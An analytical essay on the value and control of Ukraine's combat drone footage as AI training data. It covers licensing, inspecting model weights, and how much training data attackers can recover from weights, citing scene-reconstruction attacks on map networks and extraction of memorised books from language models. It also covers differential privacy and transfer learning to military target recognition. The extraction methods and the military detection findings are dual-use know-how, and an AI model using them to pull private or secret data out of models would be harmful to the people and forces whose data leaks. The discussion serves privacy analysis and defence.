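Keeping the videos makes a difference only in the third and fourth rows. In the last row the partner is shut out either way, since Ukraine could hand over everything it recorded in 2026 and still withhold what it records in 2027. Much of Steckler and Winter-Levy's argument depends on partners wanting fresh footage. That demand therefore comes from the continuing war and would exist even if partners could take files away.

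The ban still gives Ukraine some control. Model designs change quickly, and a partner that wants to train next year's design on this year's frames will have to ask Ukraine again. Ukraine also remains the only supplier of the data. If Britain held copies, a third country could get the data from Britain, perhaps on easier terms.

Steckler and Winter-Levy write that partners who walk away lose both the data they have already trained on and the stream of new data. This is true of the footage, but the partner keeps the detector, which makes the footage easier to replace. A partner with its own drones can run the detector on its own recordings, have people correct the mistakes, and use the result as a new labelled dataset, which would be much faster than labelling from scratch. Ukraine could forbid this in a licence, but it would struggle to notice a breach.

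How soon a partner must return depends on how fast its model goes out of date. CEPA describes Russian crews fitting tanks with cages and improvised armour, so a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them. While such changes continue, a partner preparing to face Russia has a strong reason to renew. A ceasefire would end the supply of new combat footage, leaving Ukraine with an archive that slowly loses value and no way to recall the models already abroad. The ban on copying would then matter more, because the archive would be all Ukraine had left to offer.

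Steckler and Winter-Levy concede that Ukraine's leverage has limits. Israel and the United States have their own combat data, though much of it comes from overhead surveillance of weaker opponents, and synthetic data is improving. Partners may invest in alternatives if Ukraine is too restrictive. They also admit that Ukraine cannot credibly threaten to cut off a stronger country on which it depends. This weakens Ukraine's leverage, although partners may still have a reason to stay on good terms.

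Since their article appeared in April, Britain and Denmark have signed agreements that give Ukraine British expertise and a share in the Danish models. But both countries firmly supported Ukraine long before they saw any of the data, so the agreements are poor evidence that the data changed anyone's behaviour. Some Ukrainians doubt that the exchange is fair. EconoTimes reports that Valerii Markus, a serviceman and former chief sergeant, publicly asked what Ukraine receives for its combat data.

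### Controlling a model after training

Ukraine would keep the most control by offering partners only a hosted model. DELTA already works roughly this way for Ukrainian units, which use the detector without having a copy. The arrangement could suit the decision support that Britain is reportedly considering, but it has a serious drawback for the ally, which would have to let Ukraine see its drone footage.

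Hosted use would not suit drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine names two common uses for models trained on its dataset. In one, a pilot picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. In the other, the drone searches an area for targets on its own. Both are valuable because they work after jamming has cut the radio link. Hosted use would need that link, so it would rule out much of what partners have come to Avengers Labs to build.

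Officials can inspect the weights before letting them leave. The best-developed guidance for this step comes from medical research, which has long used data rooms. GRAIMATTER, a British project, published recommendations for such checks in 2022, and a later project called SACRO built software to help staff carry them out. Staff attack the model themselves, using records it trained on and similar records it has never seen, to test whether its answers reveal which records were in the training set. If they try 1,000 of each, for example, the model might be extremely confident about 100 of the training records but only 1 of the others. Anyone who sees that level of confidence can be about 99% sure (100 in 101) that the model trained on the record, provided that training records and new ones were equally likely to begin with.

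A hospital worries that someone could learn whose records were in the training set, because that may reveal that a patient had cancer. Testing for this is less relevant to combat footage, since an enemy who already has a frame gains little from learning that Ukraine trained on it. He would much rather recover frames he does not have. The hospital's checks also look for models that store records outright, and this applies directly to combat footage. A dishonest developer could train a large model to store frames on purpose, so enforcing a ban on copying images depends on inspecting the weights. The Ukrainian ministry has promised to monitor compliance but has not described any such inspection.

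Even a perfect inspection would protect only the footage. A detector that has memorised none of it passes the test and still finds tanks, which is what the partner wanted. GRAIMATTER's fallback for a model that leaks too much is to keep it inside the secure environment and control who may query it, but a drone without a communications link cannot query a model held there.

Russia can also capture the weights on a drone. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front as soon as possible, and each of those drones will carry a copy of a model. Many will come down on the Russian side of the front, since electronic warfare and other countermeasures defeat a large share of missions. Both armies already study what they capture. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U attack drone and identified the Nvidia computer module that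 runs its image recognition. AI hardware can therefore reach the other side in good enough condition to examine, though identifying a chip is much easier than reading the weights stored on it.

Engineers can make the weights harder to extract from a captured drone by encrypting them, keeping the key in a tamper-resistant chip, and having the drone erase the key when it loses its target or crashes. But the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a captor has plenty of time and plenty of other drones to practise on. Strong protection also adds cost to a machine that its makers expect to lose. A Russian laboratory with a working copy of the model could test camouflage on a vehicle until the model no longer detected it. It might also use the model against Ukrainian forces, which operate some of the same Soviet-designed tanks.

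Such locks are less useful against a licensee, because a company that trained its own detector and installed it in its own drone holds the keys. Ukraine could instead deliver finished models in sealed modules, but partners would then be buying a Ukrainian product, and the platform is offered as a way for them to develop their own.

Ukraine's remaining control is over updates. It can decline to renew a licence and withhold its newest frames without access to the partner's equipment or proof of a breach. The partner can still run the old model for as long as it is good enough. That may not be long for a British company trying to recognise this month's modified Russian tanks, but a company that sells cable alarms to prisons might never need an update.

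## How much of the training data can be recovered from the weights?

Withholding the raw data protects it only if nobody can rebuild it from the weights. How much somebody could rebuild depends partly on how much information the weights can hold. Niantic's map networks average about 3 million weights each. Brachmann and colleagues use two bytes per weight. At that precision, an average Niantic network would take up about 6 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for the maps in their paper.

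A map network is too small to store all the images it was trained on. Brachmann and Prisacariu write that each network can compress thousands of images of one place. With 3,000 images, a 6-megabyte network has 2 kilobytes for each, whereas an ordinary phone photo takes up a few megabytes. Weights also hold less information than their file size suggests. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of their language models' weights from 16 to 32 bits, the amount the models could memorise rose only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. If map networks are similar, 3 million weights can hold about 1.35 megabytes, or 450 bytes per image.

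The layout of the place can be recovered from the weights. The network has to learn a doorway's position only once, even if the doorway appears in a thousand pictures. A room 5 metres square and 3 metres high has 110 square metres of walls, floor and ceiling, or 275,000 squares with sides of 2 centimetres. Each square can be in at most 250 positions along each axis, which 8 bits can express, so its three coordinates take 24 bits and the whole room takes about 0.8 megabytes. At the lower figure of 0.8 bits per weight from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, the network could hold only 0.3 megabytes, but the room would still fit on a coarser grid of 4-centimetre squares. The real requirement differs, since flat walls need fewer numbers and the network must also learn what each spot looks like, but the network clearly has enough space for a detailed floor plan with furniture.

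### Rebuilding a room from its map

Brachmann and colleagues argued that maps of this kind preserve privacy because regenerating the scene from the weights would require images of the place. In *Seeing Through the Weights*, Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested that claim using only photographs unrelated to the place.

Their attack works because a map network can only return coordinates in the place it learned, even when given a picture of a horse. Any single result is unreliable, but over many pictures the coordinates cluster on real surfaces and reveal the shapes of the room's walls and tables.

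The researchers tested attacks on maps of seven indoor scenes from the standard 7-Scenes set and five outdoor sites in Cambridge, with three levels of access. At the lowest level, the attacker could only send pictures and read the coordinates that came back. At the middle level, the attacker also ran the public, general part of the network, while the part specific to the place stayed on a server. At the highest level, the attacker had all the weights.

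Their score, F1, combines two percentages: the share of recovered points that lie close to a true surface, and the share of the true surface that has a recovered point close by. If these are 90% and 75%, the score is 2 × 90 × 75 ÷ (90 + 75), or about 82. Accelerated Coordinate Encoding (ACE), the system from Brachmann and colleagues' paper, had the following average results over the indoor scenes.

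| Attacker's access | Score when "close" means 2 cm | Score when "close" means 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 62.3 | 82.8 |
| Queries plus the general part of the network | 70.6 | 89.6 |
| All weights | 77.3 | 94.2 |

Keeping the weights on a server therefore protected the training data less than one might hope. A staircase, with its repetitive steps and blank surfaces, was the hardest scene to recover, but even its score with queries only was 72.1 at 5 centimetres.

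The "true surface" in these scores is what the map itself encodes, which the researchers found by running the original training pictures through it. This is a reasonable test of the attack, since no attack can extract what the model never learned. The scores are lower when the recovered surface is compared with records of the room itself. With full access, the score drops from 94.2 to 61.7 against a depth camera's record of the scenes, and to 69.8 against a conventional 3D reconstruction from photographs. Both comparisons probably understate somewhat how much the attack recovered, because the depth camera recorded background that the map never covered and the photographic reconstruction misses many plain surfaces.

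Results were weaker outdoors. With all the weights, the attack on ACE scored 59.0 at a tolerance of 10 centimetres and 85.9 at 30 centimetres. The attack scored lower on three related systems, at 63 to 67 for 30 centimetres. For a larger map of Aachen, the researchers recovered the streets and building fronts with a score of 91 at 5 metres, which is accurate enough to plan a route but too coarse to find a window.

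Nasypanyi and colleagues also turned the recovered points into pictures, using a second network trained on other rooms. The pictures are rough and measure only 160 by 120 pixels. Typical errors in brightness are around 17% of the full range. When the researchers scrambled the recovered information, the errors rose to 25% and the pictures were almost solid colour. The colours must be guesses, since ACE works on greyscale images. Even so, ordinary object-recognition software could identify a good part of what was in the rooms.

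The attack tended to recover more from systems that locate cameras more accurately. That makes the leak hard to fix, because the recipient wants a map that records locations precisely, and those locations are what the attacker recovers.

It might still help if a service returned only the camera's final position and not the individual coordinates, but Nasypanyi and colleagues did not test this. An earlier paper that they cite recovered some scene content from camera positions alone, so this restriction would not be a sure defence. The researchers describe full access to the weights as untypical, but it would be normal for a soldier's handset or a ground robot built to work under jamming. Anyone who captured such a device could run the attack at leisure. The attack took about five minutes per thousand pictures on a single graphics card.

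They also did not test the models that Niantic Spatial has deployed. ACE came from Niantic, and Brachmann and Prisacariu name it as a basis of the company's positioning service in 2024, so the maps from that period were probably vulnerable. The later models are harder to judge. A global model trained on millions of places may hold much less about each one than a network trained on that place alone, and Niantic Spatial's newest model, Vega, builds maps from the customer's own images.

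The company's statement in Kotaku's *Pokémon Go Data Wasn’t Shared With Drone Company, Niantic Spatial Says* (2026) is therefore partly right. Its models are "not a copy of or a means of accessing" the scans if that means the videos, because nobody has shown how to get a player's footage back. But if the weights include maps like ACE's, they do give access to the shape of the place and a blurred impression of its contents. This hardly matters for a fountain in a public square, which anyone can visit, but it would matter for the inside of the Dutch player's flat or for a military base that an army had mapped for its own robots.

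### What a language model can recite

Researchers know much more about memorisation in language models, partly because text is easy to check word for word. They can also measure it in bits. A model that predicts text can compress it too, and a passage to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to write down. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that knows the language in general but is not specific to the dataset:

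memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

The random strings are the simplest case. Each had 64 symbols from an alphabet of 2,048. A symbol takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so a string takes 704 bits, and general knowledge can't shorten it. A model that has learned the string perfectly needs almost no extra bits to encode it, so it has memorised about 704 bits. Adding up these savings over all the strings gave the figure of 3.6 bits per weight.

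Other methods give somewhat different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates 2 to 4 bits per weight, with the lower end coming from experiments on invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds that adapters hold at least 2 bits per weight on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that engineers often train instead of changing the whole model. At 2 bits per weight, an adapter with 20 million weights could hold 5 megabytes, which is a couple of thousand pages of plain text even without compression. In a data room, an adapter might look harmless because the file is small.

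Capacity is an upper limit on how much can be recovered, and the typical record in a large dataset is hard to recover. Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text without duplicates and tested whether they could complete a training passage from its opening. Models trained on very small datasets completed every passage. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell until it was no higher than for passages the models had never seen, which means that the remaining successes came from general skill at predicting text rather than memorization.

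However, an average can hide records that a model has stored in full. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved a few characters along and repeated the test, continuing to the end of the book.

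The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 1 in 1,000, which is far above chance. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 in 8, which would be good prediction for ordinary prose, would reproduce a 50-token passage with a probability of 1 in 8⁵⁰, a number with 46 digits. To reach 1 in 1,000, it must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average. As a control, the researchers tested books published after the models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them came close to the threshold.

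Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on Books3, had memorised about 0.6% of the collection's passages on average, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Two other books, which all three models in this table had trained on, differed just as widely. The table gives the share of each book that falls in passages the model reproduces with a probability of at least 1 in 100.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
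|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of *Harry Potter* when given the book's first few words. Llama 1 65B is almost as large but reproduced far less of it, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model memorises. A data holder that wants to know whether a particular report has leaked into a model has to test that report, because a low average rate of memorisation across the archive is weak evidence about any single report.

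Training data can sometimes be extracted from a model even when its weights stay on a server. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered nearly complete books from one commercial chatbot model and large parts of a book from two others, although most attempts yielded 10% of a book or less. A model may also retain text that it does not reproduce when prompted. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning increased verbatim recall of books by 2.5 to more than 15 times.

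### Why rare and repeated records leak most

Each time a record comes up in training, the weights shift slightly towards reproducing it. A passage that appears in a thousand documents causes a thousand times as many of these shifts as a passage that appears in one. Cooper and colleagues saw the effect of this repetition in Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. When they tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could complete only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which it had very probably learned from other sources.

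Rare records leak for another reason. A model can't predict them from its general knowledge of the language, so it can only lower its loss on them by storing the text itself. Storing the exact words of an ordinary sentence would barely reduce the loss, because the model can already predict most of them. Morris and colleagues found this pattern in a small model trained on mostly English text with all duplicates removed. Of its 20 most memorised passages, 17 contained text in other languages, mainly Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could write out one Japanese passage in full after seeing a single token of it.

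Military archives are likely to contain details that are both rare and often repeated. A unit's call sign may appear nowhere on the internet but stand at the top of hundreds of its reports. Removing duplicate reports would reduce the repetition, but the call sign would still be rare and would still appear in every remaining report. Standard forms add to the risk. Cooper and colleagues had to prompt the model with genuine text, and someone trying to extract an unknown report would usually have to guess how it begins. Standard forms make that guess easier because most armies' reports begin in much the same way.

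Combat footage is repetitive too. If a drone circles one position, many of the labelled frames from that flight will be nearly identical. How much this repetition puts the footage at risk depends on the kind of model. Suppose a target detector has 50 million weights, stores 3.6 bits in each, and is trained on 5 million frames. That averages 4.5 bytes per frame, enough for only a few letters of text, though the detector could still store a few unusual scenes in much more detail. Its output is boxes and labels, so an attacker cannot simply ask it to continue a picture the way one can ask a chatbot to continue a sentence. The experiments on maps and books do not show how much an attacker could rebuild from a detector, but a model trained on the same footage to generate images or descriptions would be riskier to export.

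### Limiting what one record reveals

A data holder can remove duplicates and test for leaks before releasing a model, but a failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail too. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

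Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about the record from the finished model.

Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4. A model trained without a certain field report might have a 1 in a million chance of writing out a particular sentence from that report. If the report is in the training data, the guarantee limits that chance to about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. A model trained without this guarantee might memorise the report and write out the sentence nearly every time.

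To achieve this, engineers limit how far any one record can move the weights in a training step, then add random noise to the step. If the delivery firm from the first section had trained its straight line this way, it might have published a slope of −4.03 instead of −4. A customer's prediction for a 2.5 kg parcel would change by less than five seconds. But somebody who held 999 of the 1,000 flight records could no longer recover the last one by solving the equations, because the noise would make the answer too inaccurate.

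Patterns shared by many records survive the noise. A thousand flights together move the slope towards −4 with an effect that easily outweighs noise large enough to hide one of them. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn that heavy parcels shorten flights without revealing any particular flight. A detector trained in this way on thousands of pictures of tanks with improvised cages would still learn to recognise such tanks. Ukraine could use the technique to protect an individual frame, but the recipient would still get the capability.

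The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If the same secret appears in *k* records, the factor rises from e^ε to e^(*k*ε). With ε at 2 and ten copies, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the guarantee no longer limits a 1 in a million chance. Protecting single frames would therefore do little to hide a firing position that a drone had filmed from every side. Ukraine would have to treat each flight as one record, or even all flights over the same position. It would then have tens of thousands of records instead of 5 million, and noise strong enough to hide one of them would do more damage to the model. The conflict between secrecy and usefulness is even greater for Niantic's maps. Differential privacy could hide one player's scan of a fountain among hundreds of others, but the map would be useless if it also hid the fountain.

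Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much capability a model loses when trained with differential privacy. Google trained it from scratch with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When Google's researchers prompted the model with the openings of training passages, they found no detectable memorisation. But by Google's assessment, it was only about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The loss tends to shrink as the number of records grows, because each record then has less influence and the noise matters less. The owner of a small, sensitive collection, which a large model could memorise whole, therefore tends to lose more capability than the owner of an enormous archive, where the typical record was fairly safe anyway.

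## Does a learned skill carry over to new places, targets and models?

The value of a detector trained on Ukraine's footage depends on how well it works in other places, on vehicles that don't appear in the footage, and after the partner has trained it further. If the skill carries over well, the partner hardly needs the original footage.

### Reusing what a network already knows

Each layer of an image network turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, called features, that describe the picture. After training, the early layers typically respond to edges, corners and textures, and later layers to combinations of these, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. Only the last layer turns the description into an answer such as "T-72". An edge looks much the same in a holiday photo and in drone video, so engineers seldom start from random weights. They take a network already trained on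 a huge general collection of pictures (its pre-training), replace the last layer, and fine-tune the network on a much smaller set of their own. This is called transfer learning, and Niantic Spatial's Large Geospatial Model depends on it.

How much of a trained network has to change depends on how unusual the new images are. Inkawhich (2025) tested this at the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory (*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*) with DINOv2, a network of 86 million weights that Meta had trained on internet photos. The new task was to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, where a truck appears as a patch of bright speckle. Random guessing would be 2.5% accurate.

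When a network trained on photos was frozen and only a new last layer was trained, accuracy on radar images was 37.4%. A larger, two-layer replacement reached 63.7%. Inkawhich then added adapters, which adjust the layers underneath and have only about 110,000 weights, and accuracy rose to 98.6%. Retraining all 86 million weights gave 99.0%. The features learned from photos described radar images badly, but a small correction was enough to adapt them, so the network evidently still relied mostly on its frozen weights.

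### How much data do the weights replace?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to express this benefit as an amount of data. Their models were tiny by today's standards and the work is now history, but the measure is still useful. They trained some language models on English text and then fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. Others learned Python from random weights. The "effective data transferred", D_T, is the additional Python that a model of the same size would have needed, starting from random weights, to do as well as the fine-tuned one:

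D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

- D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, in characters.
- N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.
- α sets how fast the benefit grows with the fine-tuning data. A smaller α means that the old and new kinds of data are closer.
- β sets how fast it grows with the size of the model.
- k is a constant fitted to the particular pair of datasets.

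For English to Python, Hernandez and colleagues measured k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as a short novel. Then 300,000^0.18 is 9.68 and 40,000,000^0.38 is 774, so D_T = 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or about 142 million characters. The English pre-training was worth 475 times as much Python as the model actually saw. (In the paper's graph of the same case, the ratio is closer to 1,000, so the formula is good for the order of magnitude and not much more.)

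The weights help most when the recipient has little data of its own. The multiplier falls from 475 to about 72 when the recipient has 3 million characters of Python instead of 300,000. Pre-training on data closer to the target task also helps. When half of the pre-training data was code in other programming languages, the constants changed to k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, and pre-training was worth about 550 million extra characters of Python to a recipient with 300,000.

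The formula holds only while data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what the model would need to get within 1% of its best possible performance. With more data, pre-training can hurt performance, an effect they call ossification. Models with 1 million weights did better when trained from random weights once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The experiments covered only Python and one type of network, so their constants can't be assumed to apply to tanks. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) also studies language, but it predicts the loss directly from the number of pre-training steps and fine-tuning examples rather than converting pre-training into an equivalent amount of data.

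Inkawhich's radar experiments allow a similar calculation for images, and their setup resembles that of a data holder and a recipient. Inkawhich compared three versions of DINOv2 that differed in their training before the final fine-tuning. The first was trained only on internet photos, the second also on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections, and the third on all of those plus 68,000 unlabelled images from the same collection as the test. Inkawhich then fine-tuned each version on a few labelled images per vehicle type.

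| Labelled images per type | Photos only | Plus other radar images | Plus unlabelled images from the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8% | 22.1% | 51.7% |
| 100 | 61.5% | 60.5% | 82.7% |
| 250 | 82.7% | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 96.1% |

To reach 82.7%, a recipient of the third model would need 100 labelled images per type, while a recipient of the photo-trained model would need 250. Over 40 types, that saves the recipient 6,000 labelled images without their seeing the 68,000 pictures used to train the third model. Radar images from elsewhere helped only when labels were very scarce. The data holder's own collection provided the part of the skill that a rival could not easily get from public data.

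### From everyday photos to military targets

The Dutch research organisation TNO has tested how few military pictures a general model needs. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, used models trained to match internet images with their captions. They collected photos of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72 tank and the German Boxer carrier, and used 16 of each type for training, or 288 in total. Before any fine-tuning, one mid-sized model named the right type in 55.6% of test photos, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Training a new last layer raised this to 84.0%, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 93.3%. A newer model six times as large scored 88.5% without any training on the researchers' photos.

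These results are impressive for 288 photos, but the photos came from public sources and showed the vehicles clearly. The general models' pre-training data may have included similar photos, or even some of the same ones. The study also didn't test a network trained from random weights, though with 16 photos per type, such a network would probably have done very badly.

Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) do make that comparison in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*. They trained 14 networks to pick out seabed targets in sonar images, defining targets only as objects of interest chosen in advance. Navies use this kind of sonar to hunt for mines. Each network trained on about 37,000 images from two locations, about 7,000 of which showed targets, and was tested at a third location. Half of the runs began from random weights and half from weights trained on ImageNet,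 a public collection of labelled photos of everyday things such as dogs and taxis. The score, average precision, combines the share of targets found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect model gets 100, and random guessing would get about 19.

| Network | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 19.7 | 78.6 |
| Swin-Base | 52.2 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 67.8 |
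| HiViT-Small | 53.6 | 53.7 |

All 14 networks scored higher when they started from ImageNet weights rather than random ones, and half of them gained at least 17 points. ConvNeXt-Base gained the most, but its training from random weights had gone wrong and left it no better than guessing. Pre-training on ImageNet's photos also worked better than pre-training on images that look more like sonar. ResNet-50 scored 62.8 after pre-training on ultrasound and 65.7 after radar. Moore and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's size and variety matter more than its resemblance to sonar. If they are right, it would be harder to control military capability by controlling military-looking data.

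The evidence for radar is mixed. *Weakly Contrastive Learning via Batch Instance Discrimination and Feature Clustering* (2024) reports almost no difference between ImageNet weights and random ones, and advises against using photo-trained weights for radar. On MSTAR, a standard radar set of ten mostly military vehicles, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, got 99.1% from a network with ImageNet weights and 80.6% from one that started from random weights. But the second network was also much smaller, so the gap can't all be attributed to pre-training.

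Finding a vehicle in a landscape is harder than recognising it in a cropped picture. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from TNO and several European arms companies, tested the harder task in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, using pictures no public model could have seen. They ran eight families of civilian-trained detectors on 3,316 frames recorded at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The frames showed people and vehicles, including T-72s, sometimes behind trees or in snow. The detectors only had to label each object "person" or "vehicle", yet the best average precision was 29.3%. For small objects seen from the air, no model reached 10% on a stricter version of the score.

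The researchers then fine-tuned the detectors on VisDrone, a public set of drone pictures of Chinese cities. This raised one detector's score on the aerial frames from 17.5% to 27.1% but lowered its score on the ground-level frames from 26.9% to 18.9%.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial. Their results show a gap, but they did not train a detector on military frames, so they did not measure how much of the gap such data would close. The scoring was also harsh in places, since a detector could lose marks for boxing a tank without its gun barrel, an error that would hardly matter to a gunner. Even so, this study is better evidence for the value of Ukraine's footage than the TNO photo test is against it, because drones have to find small, half-hidden vehicles and seldom get a clear close-up.

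### ChatBIT

Transfer learning also works with chatbots, and the best-known military case is ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six Chinese researchers had built this tool on an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could help gather intelligence and answer commanders' questions. They wrote that it might also be used for strategic planning and training simulations in the future.

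It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers wrote that it beat models with roughly 90% of GPT-4's ability, but they did not define performance or disclose whether anyone had put it into service. Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most language models.

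Pineau compares the dataset with the data needed to train a model from scratch, but starting from Llama was meant to avoid that need. A hundred thousand dialogues can teach a model that already writes fluently to answer in the style and format a staff officer expects. They are far less likely to teach it much about war that was not in Llama's training data, and on this point Pineau was probably right. Steckler and Winter-Levy see the same weakness in today's leading language models, which militaries increasingly use to set targeting priorities although they were trained mostly on the open internet.

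Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found that two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state aircraft maker, had described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming from aircraft. Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but because it had published the weights, it had few ways to enforce its terms. Western military researchers have since openly used Meta's weights too. Inkawhich's radar models, built by an American air force laboratory, are fine-tuned from another set of weights that Meta had published, and their quality is documented, unlike ChatBIT's. Fine-tuning may also restore knowledge that a developer left out on purpose, which the next section examines.

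### New ground, new angles, bad weather

High scores often come from tests that resemble the training data too closely. Shaya showed this by setting the middle of each MSTAR image to zero, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. A network still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. The makers of MSTAR had photographed each vehicle against its own patch of ground, and the network had learned to identify vehicles by the ground around them.

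ATRNet-STAR, the newer civilian-vehicle dataset that Inkawhich used, covers several kinds of terrain, but a network could still identify 63.3% of the vehicles from the background alone when training and test images came from the same scenes. When Shaya trained on two simple scenes and tested on cluttered ones (a factory, a town and woodland), accuracy fell from 96.8% on held-out images of the old scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. Blanking out the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

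Other changes cost anything from a few points to most of the accuracy.

| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain, from simple to cluttered scenes (radar) | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Viewing angle, 15° from the nearest one in training (radar) | 83–89% | 57% |
| Viewing angle, 45° from the nearest one in training (radar) | 83–89% | 26% |
| Sensor, a different radar frequency band | 98.6% | 95.2% |
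| Simulated snow over 30% of the picture (photos, new last layer only) | 84.0% | 43.1% |

The terrain and angle figures are Shaya's. With the same number of training images, more varied angles did not help. All that mattered was whether one of the training angles was close to the test angle. This somewhat supports Steckler and Winter-Levy's doubts about American and Israeli overhead footage, although radar and ordinary cameras may differ in this respect.

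The sensor figure is approximate because it compares two separate tests of Inkawhich's photo-trained network with adapters. But the loss was small, so a model may still be useful to a recipient with slightly different equipment. Switching from daylight to thermal cameras would be a much bigger change than switching between two radar bands.

In the snow test, van Woerden and colleagues covered photos with small grey dots. On these photos, the model with only a new last layer scored below the untouched original, which scored 49.1%. Fine-tuning the whole network avoided this. Scattered specks lowered scores far more than solid obstacles did. With about 80% of the picture covered, one model lost 22 points to vertical bars, like tree trunks, and 60 points to streaks of rain. Camouflage netting breaks up an outline much as specks do, so it might be more effective than hiding half of a tank behind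 a wall, but the researchers did not test nets.

Changes in terrain also cause trouble for detectors that use ordinary overhead pictures. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that vehicle detectors trained in one region often do poorly in another. They used an image generator to make labelled aerial pictures in the style of the new region, which improved detection by 4 to 23% over training on the old region alone.

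Unlabelled real images of the new conditions also help. Inkawhich's photo-trained network scored 23.0% on the change of terrain, while a version also trained on unlabelled images from the whole collection, including some from the test scenes, scored 47.6%. This is encouraging for a recipient, because recording a day of drone video over new ground is much easier than labelling it. A model can also perform well in a location it has never seen. After ImageNet pre-training and careful tuning, the best of Moore and colleagues' sonar networks reached an average precision of 89.5 on unfamiliar seabed.

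A recipient should distrust any score the data holder supplies. If Ukraine's partners test their detectors on frames from the same flights they trained on, a model that has only learned which field the tanks were parked in will score very well. Testing on whole flights left out of training, or better, whole sectors of the front, would give a more accurate figure.

### How combat data ages

A model can become less accurate even on the same front as Russian crews fit more of their tanks with improvised cages. Steckler and Winter-Levy don't estimate how quickly combat data becomes outdated, but suppose a detector finds 90% of bare tanks and 30% of caged ones. If one tank in ten has a cage, the detector finds 84% of all tanks. If eight in ten have cages a year later, it finds 42%, even though its weights and its detection rate for each kind of tank haven't changed.

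A network may do worse on new types of vehicle than this suggests. In another of Shaya's experiments, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not. The network scored 9.0% on those few, compared with 22.4% when none of the types had images at that angle. The extra training had made it good at the familiar types, and it mistook most of the unfamiliar ones for them. An old detector updated with new footage of only some vehicles could therefore get worse at recognizing the rest.

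Some of a model's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Edges and wheels will look the same next year, so it is mostly the later steps, which turn features into labels, that need updating. A partner might update them with a small set of new pictures. The TNO study used 16 photos per type, which suggests how small the set could be in good conditions, but the results of Liezenga and colleagues suggest that distant, half-hidden vehicles would need many more. Ukraine's supply of new footage is most useful to partners with no drones near the front, because they have no other way to get even a small set.

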